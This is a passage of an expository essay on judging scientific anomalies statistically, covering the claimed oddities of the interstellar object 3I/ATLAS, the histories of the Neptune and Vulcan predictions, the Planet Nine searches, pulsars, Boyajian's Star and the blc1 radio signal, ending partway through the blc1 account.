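The astronomer Hector Socas-Navarro illustrated this with his own traits in Tinieblas y Estrellas' *3I/ATLAS. A cat on my balcony* (2025). He is 1.94 metres tall, which he says is true of 1 per cent of people. He also has a squint (3 per cent) and Gilbert's syndrome, a harmless condition (4 per cent), and he lives on a small island (1 per cent). Multiplying these figures gives about one in ten million. One could even argue that each trait suits an alien in disguise, who might need a large costume, have trouble copying human eyes and prefer somewhere remote. But he chose the four traits because they were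 rare, and anyone with enough traits to choose from could produce a similarly small number.

Suppose astronomers measure 50 independent properties of an ordinary comet, and call a value odd if only one comet in 100 is so extreme. The chance that they find at least one oddity is

1 − 0.99^50 = 39 per cent.

If astronomers measure 50 independent properties of an ordinary comet, and call a value odd when only one comet in 20 would have it, they have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one oddity and should expect two or three. With 200 properties they should expect ten. So a list of oddities that grows from 7 to 18 as telescopes collect more data does not by itself show that the object is getting stranger. We would need to know how long the list would get for an ordinary comet studied as closely and as enthusiastically.

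Having only three known interstellar objects makes this worse. The newest of three has a two-in-three chance of being either the highest or the lowest in any given property, so over ten independent properties it should set six or seven records. 3I/ATLAS entered the Solar System at 58 kilometres per second, against 26 and 32 for the other two, but one of them had to be the fastest, and three objects are too few to show whether 58 is unusual.

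### Checking the three coincidences

The figure for the orbit is correct as far as it goes. Picture an arrow at right angles to the plane of an orbit. If orbits are tilted at random, the arrow is equally likely to point anywhere on a sphere, and the share of a sphere within an angle θ of a given point is

(1 − cos θ) / 2.

For 5 degrees this comes to 0.19 per cent, which matches the 0.2 per cent that Hibberd and colleagues give. The chance that an object comes from within 5 degrees of the planets' plane is higher, because that strip covers 8.7 per cent of the sky, but such an object can still have a steeply tilted orbit. A commenter on Freethought Blogs calculated the size of the strip instead of the chance of a small tilt, and also got the size wrong, arriving at a figure closer to 20 per cent.

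However, 3I/ATLAS goes round the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets, and Hibberd and colleagues counted only orbits in that direction. They would surely also have noticed an orbit within 5 degrees of the planets' plane if the object had travelled in the same direction as the planets. Counting both directions doubles the figure to 0.38 per cent. The 5-degree limit also comes from the object, whose orbit is tilted 4.9 degrees from that plane. Loeb counted a 9-degree match with the Wow! Signal as an anomaly, and applying the same limit to the orbit would raise the figure to 1.2 per cent.

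The approaches to the planets are much less surprising than they look. For each planet, Hibberd and colleagues took the angle between the planet and the object, as seen from the Sun, at their closest approach, and divided twice that angle by 360 degrees to get a probability. This gave 5.5 per cent for Venus, 4 per cent for Mars and 2.2 per cent for Jupiter, and they multiplied the three. Socas-Navarro objects that the angle tends to be small at the closest approach anyway, because two bodies are usually closest when they are on the same side of the Sun. The object never came closer to Venus than 0.65 times the Earth–Sun distance, and Earth regularly passes more than twice as close to Venus as that. He accepts that the approach to Jupiter was a real coincidence.

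Finding any other three of the eight planets within 10 degrees would also have seemed just as odd. The same formula gives a chance of about 0.8 per cent that at least three of the eight would be that close, 160 times the published figure.

The 0.6 per cent for the Wow! Signal comes from the formula for a sphere with θ = 9 degrees. But Loeb could also have noticed if the object had come from the direction of the nearest star, a promising planet, or some other puzzling signal. If 100 such places were scattered at random over the sky, the object would have a 46 per cent chance of coming from within 9 degrees of at least one.

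### Why multiplying exaggerates

Multiplying the three published probabilities gives about 1 in 1.7 billion. That seems decisive, but multiplication makes ordinary things look extraordinary too.

Take ten independent properties of an ordinary object, none of them remarkable. For each property, work out what share of ordinary objects are at least as far from typical as this one. For an ordinary object the answer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so it will often be something like 0.3 or 0.6. Now multiply the ten answers. Half of all ordinary objects get a product smaller than 1 in 16,000, simply because multiplying numbers below 1 makes them smaller. The statistician Ronald Fisher devised a standard correction. If n independent probabilities multiply to x, and L = −ln x, the chance that an ordinary object would get a product that small is

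x × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(n−1)/(n−1)!).

For ten probabilities whose product is 1 in 16,000, this formula gives one half, as it should. For the three published probabilities, it gives 1 in 7 million, whereas simply multiplying them gives 1 in 1.7 billion.

The formula assumes that somebody chose the three properties before looking. Suppose instead that Loeb picked the three oddest of 50 independent properties, with probabilities of 0.4 per cent for the orbit, 0.8 per cent for the planets and 0.6 per cent for the Wow! Signal. By a rough calculation, about one ordinary object in 25 would have three oddities whose probabilities multiply to a number this small. With 100 properties to choose from, it would be about one in 7. The number of properties is a guess, and the 0.6 per cent for the Wow! Signal is still too low for the reason given above. But we would expect coincidences like these to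 turn up now and then among natural objects.

Multiplying the probabilities of odd features is also wrong when the features depend on one another. Hibberd and colleagues listed the object's size and its lack of gas as separate considerations, but the size estimate assumed there was no gas, and both claims failed when gas was detected. They also listed how little fuel the object would need to reach Jupiter, how little it would need to reach Mars, and how close it came to the two planets, but it would need little fuel because it came close.

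A scoring scheme can hide the same problem. In *Quantitative Mapping of the Loeb Scale*, Trivedi and Loeb (2025) rate how unusual an object's composition is by giving each measured indicator a rarity score between 0 and 1, adding the scores to get a sum S, and calculating S/(S + 1). An ordinary comet averages 0.5 on each indicator, so if every indicator has a weight of 1, an ordinary comet with ten measured indicators would get 5/6, or 0.83, which is more than the 0.80 they assigned to 3I/ATLAS.

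### The probability that nobody gave

Even if the figure of 1 in 1.7 billion were correct, it would be the chance that a natural object has these features, but the IBTimes UK headline *Avi Loeb Calculates 3I/ATLAS is One in 100 Million Chance* is about the chance that the object is natural. Like the design arguments that Sober criticised, Loeb's list omits the probability that an artificial object would have the same features.

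An orbit this close to the planets' plane has a probability of about 0.4 per cent under a natural origin. If spacecraft builders do not care about orbital tilt, the probability is also 0.4 per cent under an artificial origin, so the Bayes factor is 1. If one craft in ten would travel in the planets' plane, the Bayes factor is about 26. Hibberd and colleagues suggest that a craft might use this plane so that its crew could measure the planets' orbits on the way in, and that travelling in the opposite direction to the planets would make it hard for us to intercept. Socas-Navarro thinks a visitor would travel in the same direction as the planets, which makes them easier to approach at low speed. Nobody has any evidence about which is right.

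The hidden closest approach to the Sun shows how a feature can seem to suit a spacecraft without being one it needs. A craft gains the most from firing its engines when it is moving fastest, at its closest point to the Sun. But 3I/ATLAS was moving so fast that its speed hardly changed as it passed. Socas-Navarro calculates that a craft braking a month earlier or later would lose only about 3 per cent of the effect. Its pilots would therefore have had little reason to time the closest approach so exactly, and the 7 per cent coincidence is not much more probable for a craft than for a comet.

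Some items on the list would have counted as evidence whichever way they turned out. *What Happened to Comet 3I/Atlas* criticizes Loeb for thinking that 'Oumuamua might be artificial because it came close to Earth, and 3I/ATLAS because it stayed far away. Socas-Navarro compares this to tossing a coin and winning on both heads and tails. He points out that Hibberd and colleagues also treated 3I/ATLAS's approach from near the bright centre of the Galaxy as a way to avoid detection, though he thinks its path in the plane of the planets made it easier to spot.

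Under the rules of probability, if a close pass by Earth is evidence for an alien craft, a distant pass must be at least slight evidence against one. Suppose that half of all alien craft would pass close to Earth but only one natural object in ten would. A close pass then has a Bayes factor of 5 in favour of a craft. A distant pass has a probability of 0.5 for a craft and 0.9 for a natural object, so its Bayes factor is 0.56, which is evidence against a craft. Assuming that different aliens want different things would weaken the evidence against a craft from a distant pass, but it would also weaken the evidence for one from a close pass.

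Loeb's estimate of 30 to 40 per cent included the possibility of a "Trojan Horse", a technological object disguised as a comet. Hibberd and colleagues mention Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which a ship from Earth disguises itself this way. Finding gas would not count against this hypothesis, since a good disguise would include gas. But a good disguise would also leave out the anomalies, so a strange ratio of nickel to iron is a little less likely if the aliens wanted the object to look like a normal comet.

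It is therefore hard to say where the 30 to 40 per cent came from. Multiplying the three published probabilities would give that figure if a spacecraft were certain to have all three features and the prior were 1 in 3 billion. Loeb states neither assumption, so readers cannot check the estimate. Jason Wright, in *Loeb's 3I/ATLAS "Anomalies" Explained*, complains that a figure around 40 per cent makes the comet sound alarming while letting Loeb deny that he called it a spacecraft.

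### Criteria fixed before the next object

The remedy is to list what would count as odd before astronomers find the next interstellar object. There is still time, because they had not found a fourth by early November 2026 (Villellas 2026, *Objeto interestelar*). The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile may well find it. The observatory had begun its ten-year survey about four months before Lapointe (2026) described its latest finds in *Rubin Observatory Spots Possible Dwarf Planet Beyond Pluto*. Astronomers expect it to discover between 6 and more than 50 interstellar objects during the survey (The Debrief, *Could Alien Technosignatures Be Detected from Interstellar Objects Like 3I/ATLAS?*).

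The same article lists four things to look for, taken from the review *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects*: accelerations that escaping gas and sunlight cannot explain, unusual colours or spectra, unnatural shapes, and transmissions. These are good categories, but each needs an exact measurement and a threshold before anyone can use it as a test. Without them, "unusual colour" could cover almost any colour.

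The thresholds would have to be strict, because testing 50 objects against ten criteria gives 500 chances for a false alarm. If one natural object in 100 meets each criterion, there should be about five false alarms, and the chance of at least one is over 99 per cent. To keep the chance of any false alarm to 1 per cent, each criterion must be one that only one natural object in 50,000 would meet.

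The three interstellar objects known so far are too few to set such a threshold. Astronomers have studied many more comets from our own Solar System, but the carbon dioxide in 3I/ATLAS suggests that comets from elsewhere can differ from ours. For now, the criteria have to rest on what natural bodies can physically do. Trivedi and Loeb propose some criteria of this kind, which would raise an object's rating at once, whatever its other scores, if astronomers confirmed a persistent narrowband signal from it, or saw it release smaller objects or manoeuvre in ways that gravity and escaping gas cannot explain. They published these rules in September 2025, so astronomers can fairly apply them to the next object.

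The oddities of 3I/ATLAS could also go on the list, as predictions about later objects. Suppose that one interstellar object in three is a spacecraft, roughly the chance Loeb gave for 3I/ATLAS, and that half of these craft travel within 5 degrees of the planets' plane, moving either with or against the planets. About one in six of the next objects should then travel that close to the plane. If all interstellar objects are natural, only about one in 260 should, with some adjustment for where Rubin looks. If none of the next 20 objects does, the odds on the spacecraft hypothesis fall by a factor of nearly 40. If exactly two do, the odds rise by a factor of about 75.

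## Stating in advance what would confirm or refute a claim

Astronomers can test the spacecraft hypothesis on the next 20 interstellar objects because it comes with a number and because nobody has seen those objects yet. The same approach works for most claims that have rivals. Before anyone makes the observation, researchers should:

1. List the rival explanations, including dull ones such as chance, faulty instruments and uneven searching.
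2. Find a discriminating observation, one whose expected result differs between the rivals, and calculate how large the difference is.
3. Name the instrument that will make it and the date by which the data should be in.
4. Fix the results that will count for and against the claim, and the range in between that will settle nothing.
5. Ask the claim's proponents which result would make them give it up.

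People tend to skip the last two steps, which lets a proponent read almost any result as encouraging. Astronomers have had the most practice with all five steps, through searching for planets that nobody has seen.

### Neptune and Vulcan

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used the errors in Uranus's calculated path to work out where an unseen planet would have to be, and sent the position to Johann Galle in Berlin. Galle found Neptune on the night the letter arrived, 23 September 1846, less than one degree from the predicted position.

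This was a risky prediction, one that would probably have failed if the hypothesis were false. The planets all lie close to a single line around the sky, so a planet that had nothing to do with Uranus's errors could have been anywhere along its 360 degrees. The chance of such a planet being within a degree of Le Verrier's predicted position was 2 in 360. The discovery therefore favours his planet over an unrelated one by a Bayes factor of about 180. Uranus's errors alone could not have provided such strong evidence, because Le Verrier had chosen the planet's mass and orbit to reproduce them.

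Le Verrier predicted Neptune's direction well but got much of the rest wrong. He gave the planet about twice its actual mass and an orbit about a fifth too wide. But Uranus had overtaken Neptune in the early 1820s, when the pull between them was strongest, so the discrepancies in Uranus's motion determined Neptune's direction far better than its mass or orbit.

In 1859 Le Verrier applied the same reasoning to Mercury, whose elongated orbit slowly turns. The orbit was turning 38 arcseconds per century faster than the known planets could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). He proposed a planet, or a ring of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun that March, and Le Verrier calculated an orbit for the planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers watched for it on the dates he forecast and searched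 beside the Sun during eclipses. A few thought they saw it, but nobody could confirm their reports. Le Verrier still believed in Vulcan when he died in 1877.

In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated from general relativity that Mercury's orbit should turn by an extra 43 arcseconds per century, without assuming an undiscovered planet. Astronomers at the time estimated the extra turn at 45 arcseconds, give or take 5.

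Le Verrier's reasoning was as good in 1859 as in 1846. An unexplained motion is a good reason to suspect an unseen mass, and his earlier prediction had led to the discovery of Neptune. But Galle needed only one night to check that prediction, while no one searching for Vulcan set a date after which failure to find it would count against its existence. Astronomers could blame every failed search on the Sun's glare or a small error in the orbit.

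Einstein's result counted heavily as evidence even though astronomers had known about the discrepancy for half a century, because he could not adjust his theory to fit it. Vulcan, the proposed planet inside Mercury's orbit, could have caused almost any amount of extra turning, depending on its mass and distance. If every figure up to 100 arcseconds was equally likely beforehand, Vulcan had a 1 in 10 chance of producing one between 40 and 50, whereas general relativity had to give 43. That is a Bayes factor of about 10 for Einstein over Vulcan, before counting the failed searches for the planet. So whether a prediction came before the observation matters less than whether the claim's defenders could have adjusted the claim to fit, though announcing the prediction first is the simplest way to prove that they didn't adjust it.

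Pluto's discovery shows why a prediction about a planet needs a mass as well as a position. Percival Lowell calculated where a planet beyond Neptune should be. As NASA recounts, his search led indirectly to Pluto in 1930, and astronomers at first thought Pluto was as massive as the Earth. It has less than 1 per cent of that mass, far too little to disturb Uranus noticeably, so its discovery near the position Lowell calculated was a coincidence.

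### Six orbits that point the same way

Since 2016 astronomers have been testing another claim of this kind. Thousands of icy bodies orbit the Sun beyond Neptune, which is 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, or 30 astronomical units (au). Some have elongated orbits that take them hundreds of au from the Sun. A few, such as Sedna, which never comes within 76 au of the Sun, stay too far from Neptune for its gravity to have put them in these orbits.

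*Evidence for a Distant Giant Planet in the Solar System* (Batygin and Brown, 2016) examined the six known bodies whose average distance from the Sun was more than 250 au. All six come closest to the Sun on the same side of it, and their orbits tilt in much the same direction. The known planets should turn such orbits at different rates, so the alignment would disappear over billions of years unless something maintained it. Batygin and Brown calculated that a planet of ten Earth masses or more could maintain it, if the planet had an elongated orbit pointing the opposite way. Such a planet, now called Planet Nine, would also explain Sedna and some bodies with steeply tilted orbits. Because the hypothesis was not designed to explain these other orbits, its success with them is stronger evidence than its success with the alignment.

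To estimate the chance of a coincidence, Batygin and Brown made 100,000 random draws of six bodies from those with average distances above 50 au that never come inside Neptune's orbit. The bodies' closest points to the Sun were bunched as tightly as the observed ones in only 0.7 per cent of the draws, and their tilts in only 1 per cent. Multiplying the two gave 0.007 per cent. Fisher's correction for multiplied probabilities raises that to about 0.07 per cent, which is still small enough to need an explanation. However, Batygin and Brown seem to have chosen the 250 au limit that picked out the six observed bodies after seeing the orbits.

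### Where astronomers had looked

The best alternative explanation is that the pattern comes from where astronomers pointed their telescopes. A body on a long, thin orbit is bright enough to see only near its closest point to the Sun, so surveys find bodies whose closest points lie in the parts of the sky they searched. If most surveys searched the same parts, the orbits they found would line up whether or not there was a planet.

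Batygin and Brown thought observational bias was an unlikely explanation because a different survey had found each of the six objects. Later work modelled the bias directly. *Observational bias and the clustering of distant eccentric Kuiper belt objects* (2017) estimated that evenly spread orbits would produce the bunching of the points where they come closest to the Sun 1.2 per cent of the time, and both the bunching and the aligned tilts 0.025 per cent of the time. In *Orbital clustering in the distant solar system* (2019), Brown and Batygin put the chance of both at 0.2 per cent, about 30 times the original figure, and later revised it to 0.4 per cent.

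*Constraining Planet Nine with Pulsar Timing* (Taylor, Fonseca and Glaser, 2026) summarises the evidence against clustering among distant bodies. Those found by the Outer Solar System Origins Survey, whose biases were carefully tracked, fit an even spread. A 2021 analysis of three surveys also found no evidence of clustering. However, a handful of bodies can fit an even spread and modest clustering equally well.

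Siraj, Chyba and Tremaine (2026), in *Measuring Apsidal Clustering*, devised a test that does not depend on where surveys looked. Suppose astronomers find a body at longitude 100 degrees, and its distance and the shape of its orbit imply that it is 40 degrees from its closest point. That point is at 60 degrees if the body is now moving outwards, and at 140 degrees if it is moving inwards. A telescope pointing at that spot would detect either kind equally well. So the chance that the closest point is at 60 degrees is

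f(60°) / [f(60°) + f(140°)],

where f is how common each direction is among all such orbits. With no clustering, this is 50 per cent. If the orbits cluster around 60 degrees as strongly as in Siraj and colleagues' simulations, it is 70 per cent.

A body whose closest point is on the predicted side is thus 1.4 times as probable with clustering as without it, and a body on the other side is 0.6 times as probable. Each body is weak evidence, so the test needs many. If 42 of 60 such bodies were on the predicted side, the Bayes factor would be 1.4^42 × 0.6^18, or about 140 in favour of clustering. If 30 were, it would be about 190 against. If the count were between 31 and 41, the Bayes factor would not reach 100 in either direction, and the count would fall in that range nearly half the time. Many real bodies are less informative than those in this example, so astronomers would probably need more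 than 60.

Siraj and colleagues used a sample of 25 distant objects. The orbits in their earlier sample of 21 clustered at a significance of 2.7 sigma (standard deviations), and adding four objects reduced this to 1.9. Most of the drop came from 2017 OF201 and 2023 KQ14, whose orbits point away from the rest. In simulations that Taylor and colleagues cite, Planet Nine usually ejects 2017 OF201 from the Solar System.

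Even 1.9 sigma probably overstates the evidence. Siraj and colleagues convert their fit into sigmas as if they had adjusted one number, but they adjusted three: the strength of the clustering and the two angles of its direction. Allowing for that, I roughly calculate that randomly oriented orbits would have a 6 per cent chance of matching the earlier result and a 30 per cent chance of matching the new one. They also picked the lower limit on orbit size, 160 au, that gave the strongest clustering. The best-fitting direction has moved from 43 degrees with 11 bodies to 151 degrees with 25, and remains uncertain by tens of degrees. Counting future bodies on "the predicted side" is therefore a fair test only if the side is named beforehand.

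### The predicted planet and the searches for it

Le Verrier could work out where Neptune was because its gravity had altered Uranus's motion within a few decades. The orbits of the distant bodies reflect an average pull over billions of years. They indicate the size and orientation of Planet Nine's orbit but not the planet's current position, so astronomers have to search the whole orbit.

The predicted orbit of Planet Nine has changed too. In 2016 Batygin and Brown's example planet had ten Earth masses and an average distance of 700 au. They revised the orbit in *The orbit of Planet Nine* (2021), and the usual estimate is now 5 to 10 Earth masses at about 380 to 500 au. In *Orbit of a Possible Planet X* (2024), Siraj, Chyba and Tremaine found that distant objects' orbits cluster only in the direction of their closest points to the Sun. They prefer a planet of about 4.4 Earth masses at 290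 au, which barely overlaps the 2021 range.

Lykawka, Bernardinelli and Horner (2026), in *Signatures of an Earth-class Planet in the Distant Solar System*, argue for a planet of only one or two Earth masses to explain bodies like Sedna and the steeply tilted orbits, not the alignment. Their simulations reproduce the tilts and closest distances to the Sun of the bodies that the Dark Energy Survey found, but not the sizes of their orbits. All these revisions are legitimate responses to data, but each proposed planet is a separate claim with its own prior, and a search that excludes one may barely change the probability of the others.

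A planet that distant would be very faint, because sunlight weakens on its way out and again on its way back. The planet's brightness falls with the fourth power of its distance, so doubling the distance makes it 16 times fainter. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where five magnitudes more means 100 times fainter. Neptune is about magnitude 7.8, so Planet Nine at magnitude 21.5 would be about 300,000 times fainter than Neptune.

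Brown and Batygin made their 2021 prediction of Planet Nine's orbit testable by publishing 100,000 simulated planets that fitted it, each with a position and a brightness, so that astronomers could count how many a survey would have found. Brown, Holman and Batygin (2024), in *A Pan-STARRS1 Search for Planet Nine*, did this with five years of images. They began with 1.26 billion detections that appeared in the same place on only one night, nearly all of them noise, and discarded four-fifths as probable errors. They then looked for any nine detections that fitted a single orbit and found none. To learn how faint an object each night's images could show, they checked which of 500,000 known asteroids appeared in them. The search would have detected about 69 per cent of the simulated planets at least nine times.

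The Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey in California, had already excluded 56 per cent of the simulated planets. The Dark Energy Survey covered much less of the predicted path, but *Limits on the Detection of Planet Nine in the Dark Energy Survey* (Belyakov, Bernardinelli and Brown, 2022) reports that it would have found 87 per cent of the simulated planets that crossed its area. That excluded another 5 per cent of the total. The three surveys together rule out 78 per cent.

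That is a share of the simulated planets, not of the sky. The Bayes factor for finding nothing is 0.22, so someone who gave the 2021 planet a 50 per cent chance of existing should now give it about 18 per cent. The result is only weak evidence about Siraj and colleagues' planet or Lykawka and colleagues' smaller one, because Brown and colleagues searched only for motions and distances that fitted the 2021 orbit.

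Most of the remaining possibilities are fainter than magnitude 21 and lie near the plane of our Galaxy, the band of the Milky Way, where crowded stars make a faint moving dot hard to pick out. *Observational constraints on the orbit and location of Planet Nine* (2016) had already excluded much of the sky around the planet's predicted closest point, except near the Galactic plane. Holman, Napier and Kurlander (2025), in *A Pan-STARRS Search for Distant Planets*, tested their search with simulated objects spread evenly over the sky. They found 642 bodies beyond Neptune but no planet, and concluded that the remaining possibilities are highly concentrated near the plane. Away from the plane, the planet has been ruled out more firmly in some places than in others. In one field, *A targeted, parallax-based search for Planet Nine* (2025) put the chance that the 2024 search would have missed the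 planet at 8 to 50 per cent, depending on the spot.

### What Rubin had found by late 2026

The Rubin Observatory's ten-year survey formally began on 29 June 2026 (Cerati, 2026, *Precovering Rubin Trans-Neptunian Discoveries in Thirteen Years of DECam Archival Data*). A search of the observatory's earlier images had already found 2,440 new bodies beyond Neptune. None is a planet. The intrinsically brightest, 2026 ED138, is at most about 1,500 kilometres across, smaller than Pluto. Holman, Jurić and colleagues (2026), in *2026 ED138*, explain that earlier surveys missed it because it lies far south and near the crowded Galactic plane. No survey has yet searched within 10 degrees of that plane to the same depth, but Rubin photographs those fields routinely.

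The new bodies cannot yet settle the clustering question either, because astronomers do not know most of their orbits well enough. A distant body moves so slowly that a few weeks of positions fit a huge range of orbits. Hemmann, Gladman and colleagues (2026), in *First multi-opposition recoveries of large-orbit LSST TNOs*, followed up three Rubin discoveries whose first calculated orbits each had an average distance from the Sun of more than 100 au. One, 2025 LS2, seems to average about 500 au. The other two turned out to be common bodies at about 39 au. heise online's *Vera C. Rubin Observatory detects 11,000 new asteroids in the solar system* had already reported that one of those two, 2025 MX348, travels about 1,000 au from the Sun.

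Old images can shorten the wait. Cerati searched 13 years of archived images and found earlier detections of 517 Rubin discoveries. These detections extended the typical observation record from 71 days to ten years and reduced the uncertainty in the objects' orbit sizes about a hundredfold.

### Weighing the Solar System with pulsars

Taylor and colleagues propose a test that does not rely on finding the planet or on the distant bodies. An unseen planet would pull the whole Solar System slightly towards itself, which would gradually change the rate at which the regular radio pulses of pulsars reach us. The change would have opposite signs for pulsars on opposite sides of the sky.

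The pull is proportional to the planet's mass divided by the square of its distance, so a planet of 4 Earth masses at 300 au would pull as hard as one of 16 Earth masses at 600 au. To tell them apart, astronomers must also measure how the pull changes over time and how the rate of that change varies. The data that Taylor and colleagues used would need to be 1.3 to 1.7 times more sensitive to start constraining the 2021 planet, and 1.6 to 2.2 times more sensitive for Siraj and colleagues' planet. Longer records and more pulsars should provide that. Two physicists suggested in 2020 that the unseen mass could be a small black hole left over from the early universe. The test would also work for such a black hole, which no search for reflected sunlight could find.

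### What would settle it

In June 2026 Batygin said that Rubin's discoveries could reveal Planet Nine or show that the orbital patterns were never real, according to Space Daily (2026). He named the instrument and accepted that he could be wrong, but gave no threshold in that statement. Someone who accepts the version of Planet Nine proposed in 2021 could promise to abandon it if Rubin finds nothing along the Galactic plane and 60 well-measured new orbits show no alignment. Switching to a lighter or more distant planet after that would be a new claim, fitted to the old orbits after the fact.

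The tilts of the orbits are a weaker test. Lykawka and colleagues report that models with only the known planets put fewer than about 1 to 3 per cent of distant bodies on orbits tilted more than 45 degrees. Surveys find 2 to 3 per cent, even though such bodies are harder to detect. But a passing star or a smaller planet might have tilted them instead, and one earlier study found that Planet Nine would tilt too many.

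The table below is for the 2021 planet. Its deadline comes from Taylor and colleagues' expectation that Rubin may find such a planet by the end of the decade, and its counts come from the 60-body example.

| Observation | Expected with the planet | Expected without it | What each result would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin images of the predicted path, including the Galactic plane, by the end of 2030 | A faint dot moving on an orbit like the 2021 one | Only small bodies | Finding it would settle the matter once astronomers had weighed it. Finding nothing would remove most of the remaining 22 per cent, but not a much smaller or darker object. |
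| Closest points of 60 new distant bodies with well-measured orbits | About 42 on the side named in advance | About 30 on that side | 42 or more: at least 100 to 1 for clustering. 30 or fewer: at least 100 to 1 against. Anything between: undecided. |
| Pulsar timing, about twice as sensitive as now | A pull towards one point in the sky | No pull beyond that of the known bodies | A pull would show telescopes where to look, and would reveal even a black hole. No pull would exclude planets above a given mass at each distance, however dark. |
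| Share of distant bodies with orbits tilted more than 45 degrees, corrected for survey bias | Well above 3 per cent | At most 1 to 3 per cent | A high share would favour some extra disturbance, but not Planet Nine in particular. A low share would count against it. |

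## Observations that separate natural from technological causes

The evidence for Planet Nine could instead be explained by chance or uneven searching, whereas a suspected technosignature could come from a natural process that nobody has recognised or from human technology. Which of these last two explanations matters more varies from case to case, as does the observation that can rule it out.

### Pulses that kept time

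In the summer of 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed a patch of what she called "scruff" on the paper charts from a new radio telescope, always from the same part of the sky. In November she ran the chart recorder faster, and the scruff turned out to be a train of pulses 1.337 seconds apart. Bell and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, found that the interval stayed constant to better than one part in 10 million. They suspected interference from something on Earth, but the source returned to the telescope's view about four minutes earlier each day, as the stars do, and another telescope at Cambridge detected it too. The group half-jokingly labelled it LGM-1, for "little green men".

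The pulses were too short to come from an ordinary star, because a body cannot brighten and fade as a whole faster than light can cross it. At any one frequency a pulse lasted about 16 thousandths of a second, so the source could be at most 4,800 kilometres across, less than half the width of the Earth. Wright uses the same argument to conclude that a flash lasting an extremely small fraction of a second would have to be artificial, because a natural source must be large to be visible from another star. The Cambridge pulses were not short enough to require an artificial source. A neutron star, the collapsed core of a dead star, is only about 20 kilometres across, and light crosses it in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Theorists had proposed such stars in the 1930s, but nobody had knowingly observed one.

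Hewish looked for a Doppler shift, the change in the spacing of pulses when their source moves towards or away from the observer. A transmitter on a planet like ours would circle its star at about 30 kilometres per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the interval between pulses would shrink and grow by up to one part in 10,000 over the planet's year. That is a thousand times the smallest change the Cambridge group could detect. After several weeks Hewish had found only the variation produced by the Earth's motion.

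This ruled out a transmitter on most planets, but not one whose orbit we see almost exactly face-on, one drifting in space, or one whose operators corrected for their own motion. Timing the pulses was a good way to look for orbital motion. In 1992 astronomers timing another pulsar (the name these sources soon received) found a small periodic variation, caused by planets pulling the pulsar back and forth. These were the first confirmed planets outside the Solar System.

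Just before Christmas 1967 Bell found a second source, with pulses 1.19 seconds apart, in a different part of the sky. The group had found four by the time it published its discovery in February 1968. Bell later said it was very unlikely that two lots of little green men would signal to the same planet at the same time and at the same improbable frequency. A new kind of star, however, should appear in many parts of the sky. The argument is persuasive, but it assumes that different sources would come from different civilisations, and one civilisation could have beacons around many stars.

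The stronger evidence that pulsars are natural came from testing the rival explanation. Thomas Gold argued in 1968 that the pulses came from spinning neutron stars that swept a beam past the Earth on every turn. Such a star must lose energy, so its pulses should gradually slow down. Within a year astronomers had found a pulsar in the Crab Nebula that flashed 30 times a second, and it was slowing down. A white dwarf, which theorists had also considered, would fly apart if it spun that fast. Gold's hypothesis could have failed this test, whereas nobody had predicted how an alien beacon's pulses would change over the years.

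### The colour of a shadow

NASA's Kepler space telescope monitored some 150,000 stars from 2009 to 2013 for the slight, regular dimming that a planet causes when it passes in front of its star. Volunteers who inspected the data by eye noticed unusual dimming in one star, now usually called Boyajian's Star after Tabetha Boyajian, who led the first study of it. Its light dropped by about 15 per cent in 2011 and by up to about 22 per cent in 2013. The dips came at irregular intervals, lasted for days and had no common shape. A planet the size of Jupiter would block less than 1 per cent of this star's light, and an opaque disc would have to be nearly half as wide as the star to block 22 per cent.

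Boyajian's team thought a swarm of comets was the most likely cause of the star's deep, irregular dips in brightness. In 2015 Jason Wright and colleagues pointed out that a swarm of enormous artificial structures would also produce such dips. Astronomers can tell the two apart by colour, because a solid object blocks red and blue light equally, while dust grains smaller than the wavelength of light block more blue than red, which is why the Sun looks red through haze. Kepler could not distinguish them because it measured all visible light through one broad filter.

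Boyajian raised money from the public to have a network of telescopes watch the star. In May 2017 the star began to dim again, and it dimmed four times that year, by 1 to 2.5 per cent each time. Observers around the world measured the dips through several filters, and Boyajian's team published the results in January 2018. The dips were roughly twice as deep in blue light as in near-infrared light, so the cause must be mostly fine dust, with grains much smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. However, the team could not exclude changes in the star itself.

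This result also limits how much solid material there could have been. An opaque object blocks the same share of light at every wavelength. If a dip is 2 per cent deep in blue and 1 per cent deep in the near infrared, opaque objects can have blocked at most 1 per cent of the light, and only if the dust blocked no infrared. Solid structures could therefore have caused no more than half of the blue-light dimming in any of these dips.

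Nobody observed the 22 per cent dip through more than one filter, so its colour is unknown. The 2017 dips were about ten times shallower, so they may not have the same cause, although that is the natural assumption. Apart from the dips, the star also faded by about 3 per cent over Kepler's four years. The 2018 measurements did not test the colour of this slow fading, but a 2017 study with the Swift and Spitzer space telescopes found that the star was fading about four times as fast in ultraviolet light as in the infrared. That too suggests dust, though with somewhat larger grains.

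The source of the dust is still unexplained. Starlight should quickly blow such fine grains away, so something must have released them recently. Yet astronomers have found no excess infrared light from warm dust near the star. Suggested sources include comets and the remains of a broken-up moon, but no one has yet used any of them to predict the star's next dip successfully. The colour test therefore ruled out one explanation of the 2017 dips but did not establish which of the others is right.

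### A radio signal that passed its first test

Natural causes can hardly explain a radio signal with a narrow enough range of frequencies. The atoms of a gas move in all directions, and their Doppler shifts spread any signal they emit over a range of frequencies. Wright notes that a signal narrower than this spread must be technological. Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search for technosignatures, found one in data from the Parkes radio telescope in Australia. The signal was less than 4 hertz wide at 982 megahertz, which corresponds to a spread in speed of just over a metre per second. Hydrogen atoms move at roughly 300 metres per second even in a gas cloud 10 degrees above absolute zero, so the only question was whose technology had produced the signal.

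The telescope was pointing at Proxima Centauri, the closest star to the Sun, which has a planet in the zone where liquid water is possible. The observers mainly wanted to study the star's flares, and the technosignature search used the same data, which covered 26 hours over six days from 29 April 2019. In the first day's data, software picked out a signal later named blc1, for "Breakthrough Listen candidate 1".

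In the on-and-off-target test, used in the invented radio example at the start, a signal from the star should vanish when the telescope turns away, while nearby interference usually stays. The telescope alternated 30 minutes on Proxima with 5 minutes on other sources. Over about five hours, blc1 appeared in five of the observations of Proxima and, as far as anyone could tell, in none of the observations of other sources.

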